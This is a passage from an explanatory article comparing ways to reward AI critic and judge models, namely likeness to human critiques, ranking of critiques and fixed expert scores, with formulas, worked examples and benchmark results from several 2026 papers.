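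Wang and colleagues instead reward a judge for putting the most important reasons first. They split each human explanation into separate reasons and have the judge list its own in order of importance. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single vague statement can't count as several. If the human gave $H$ reasons, the score is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k \text{ matched}} P_k$$

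where $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match, and the sum covers only the positions where the reason matches. This is a standard measure of search results called average precision. The judge earns this score if it picks the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the human gave four reasons and the judge lists three of them, for a score of 0.75. Adding a reason the human didn't give lowers the score to 0.48 if it comes first, but leaves it at 0.75 if it comes last. The judge can therefore end its list with a reason it thinks the human may have missed without lowering its score, though it gets no credit for that reason.

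Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to train a model that writes a checklist of key points for each pair of answers. A second model labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on how the judge's critique deals with it. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With two matched points and one missing, $q$ is 0.8. If the judge had got the third point wrong instead of leaving it out, $q$ would be 0.67. Points outside the checklist don't affect $q$, whether they are true or invented.

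### Does rewarding likeness improve the judge?

All three papers report improvements over rewarding only the right choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% accuracy on seven benchmarks without the bonus. The paper gives the average with the bonus as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain was probably about two points.

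Wang and colleagues found a larger effect. Their 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% when they rewarded only the choice. The share of human reasons that the judge also gave rose from 25% to 37% with their reward, but fell to 21% when they rewarded only the choice. On creative-writing examples from other annotators, this share rose only from 24% to 25% with their method. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge's choices stopped following from its own arguments.

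Li and colleagues retrained versions of both earlier methods alongside their own. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Right choice and F1 likeness | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Right choice and ordered reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, the two earlier methods made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues' method was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs that had human critiques. The other two methods applied what they learned from human critiques to the remaining pairs.

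EnGRICH's advantage comes only partly from the likeness score, since the Gemma judge still averaged 68.2% without that part of the reward. The researchers also use the checklist when every attempt by the judge picks the wrong answer. They show the judge which key points it missed or got wrong and let it try again, without revealing the right choice. The likeness score mattered more for the critiques. Without it, the share of right choices that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%, although "reliable" here again meant agreeing with a human critique.

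Better reasons may matter most when a judge is used to train another model. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges by the quality of the models trained with them. That quality correlated only weakly (0.37) with how often a judge chose correctly on HelpSteer3, but strongly (0.95) with how often it chose correctly and gave reasons that matched a reference. They compared only a handful of judges, several of which they had trained themselves, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the difference is large.

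In that study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations or merged them from several human reviews. This is much cheaper than having people write them, but the judge learns to resemble Gemini as well as people. Lai and colleagues concede that strict matching could penalise valid reasoning that differs from the reference, but they consider this a minor problem in practice because the strongest models rarely fail the matching test. Those models might agree with the references because language models tend to give similar reasons, so their agreement doesn't show whether the test would fairly score a human who gave a different reason.

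### How ranking compares

The four invented critiques of the program with `[[]] * n` show how the designs differ. Suppose the human critique mentions only the planted error, as a gold critique would, and an expert would grade the program 0. Critiques A, B and C identify the error and give the program a grade of 0, while D criticises only a name and gives it 0.5. The F1 column counts every point in a critique, including minor ones.

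| Critique | Possible overall rating | DeepSeek's reward | F1 likeness | EnGRICH's $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the planted error | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: the planted error and the bug in `reverse_list` | 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C: the planted error, the name and a false claim | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D: only the name | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the overall rating ranks B first. DeepSeek's reward gives nothing extra for the second bug, and F1 lowers B's score for reporting it. DeepSeek's reward also gives C and D the same score, although C found the serious error.

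These methods were built for proofs and for pairs of answers, so the table only illustrates their formulas. None of the papers includes a critic trained on people's rankings of critiques, so they offer no direct experimental comparison. The next table lists the main differences.

| | Ranking critiques | Expert scores | Likeness to human critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Ratings of several critiques of one answer | Grades for answers, and a score for each critique | Their own critiques |
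| Main cost | Rating tens of thousands of critiques | Expert time, which automatic labelling can reduce | Writing critiques, then running a matching model during training |
| What goes unrewarded | Whatever raters don't notice | Further flaws once the grade is right; importance and clarity | Whatever the human writers left out |
| Can a true point that no human made earn credit? | Yes, if the rater recognises it as true | Only if it helps the checker reach the right grade | No, if the comparison is with a human critique; F1 even penalises it |

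The last entry has a partial exception. On pairs without a human critique, EnGRICH's checklist comes from a model, so it can include points that nobody wrote down for that pair.

Ranking has its biggest advantage when critics find more errors than people do. CriticGPT caught many more planted errors than human reviewers. If OpenAI had rewarded it for matching those reviews, it would have received no reward for finding errors the reviewers missed, a limit similar to that of imitation training in 2022. Raters who rank critiques can give credit for such errors once a critique points them out.

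Rewarding likeness to a human critique has an advantage when training changes what a critic writes. A human critique can serve as a standard for any number of new critiques, whereas a reward model trained on rankings has to score kinds of critique that no rater has seen. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* illustrates the problem with a model trained to predict the likeness reward for pairs without human critiques. When kept fixed, this model became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, but it stayed accurate when the researchers kept updating it with fresh comparisons to human critiques. To keep a reward model trained on rankings accurate in the same way, developers would need raters to compare new critiques.

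Fixed scores are better than rankings at ruling out false claims. If all four critiques of an answer contain only invented flaws, one still ranks first, while DeepSeek's rules give all four a score of 0. A clear or thorough critique can also rank well despite a false claim. Multiplying the reward by a score for truthfulness prevents this when every claim is false, but only halves the reward when some claims are true. The truthfulness score is also limited by how well the experts recognise false claims and how well the second model learns to do so from them.

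A developer could combine ranking with a separate check for false claims, but not by multiplying the two scores as DeepSeek did. Scores learned from rankings have no fixed zero and can be negative, so halving a score of −2 to penalize false claims would raise it to −1. The developer would have to subtract a penalty instead. Choosing its size means deciding how many false claims a serious finding makes up for, a question raters answered differently.
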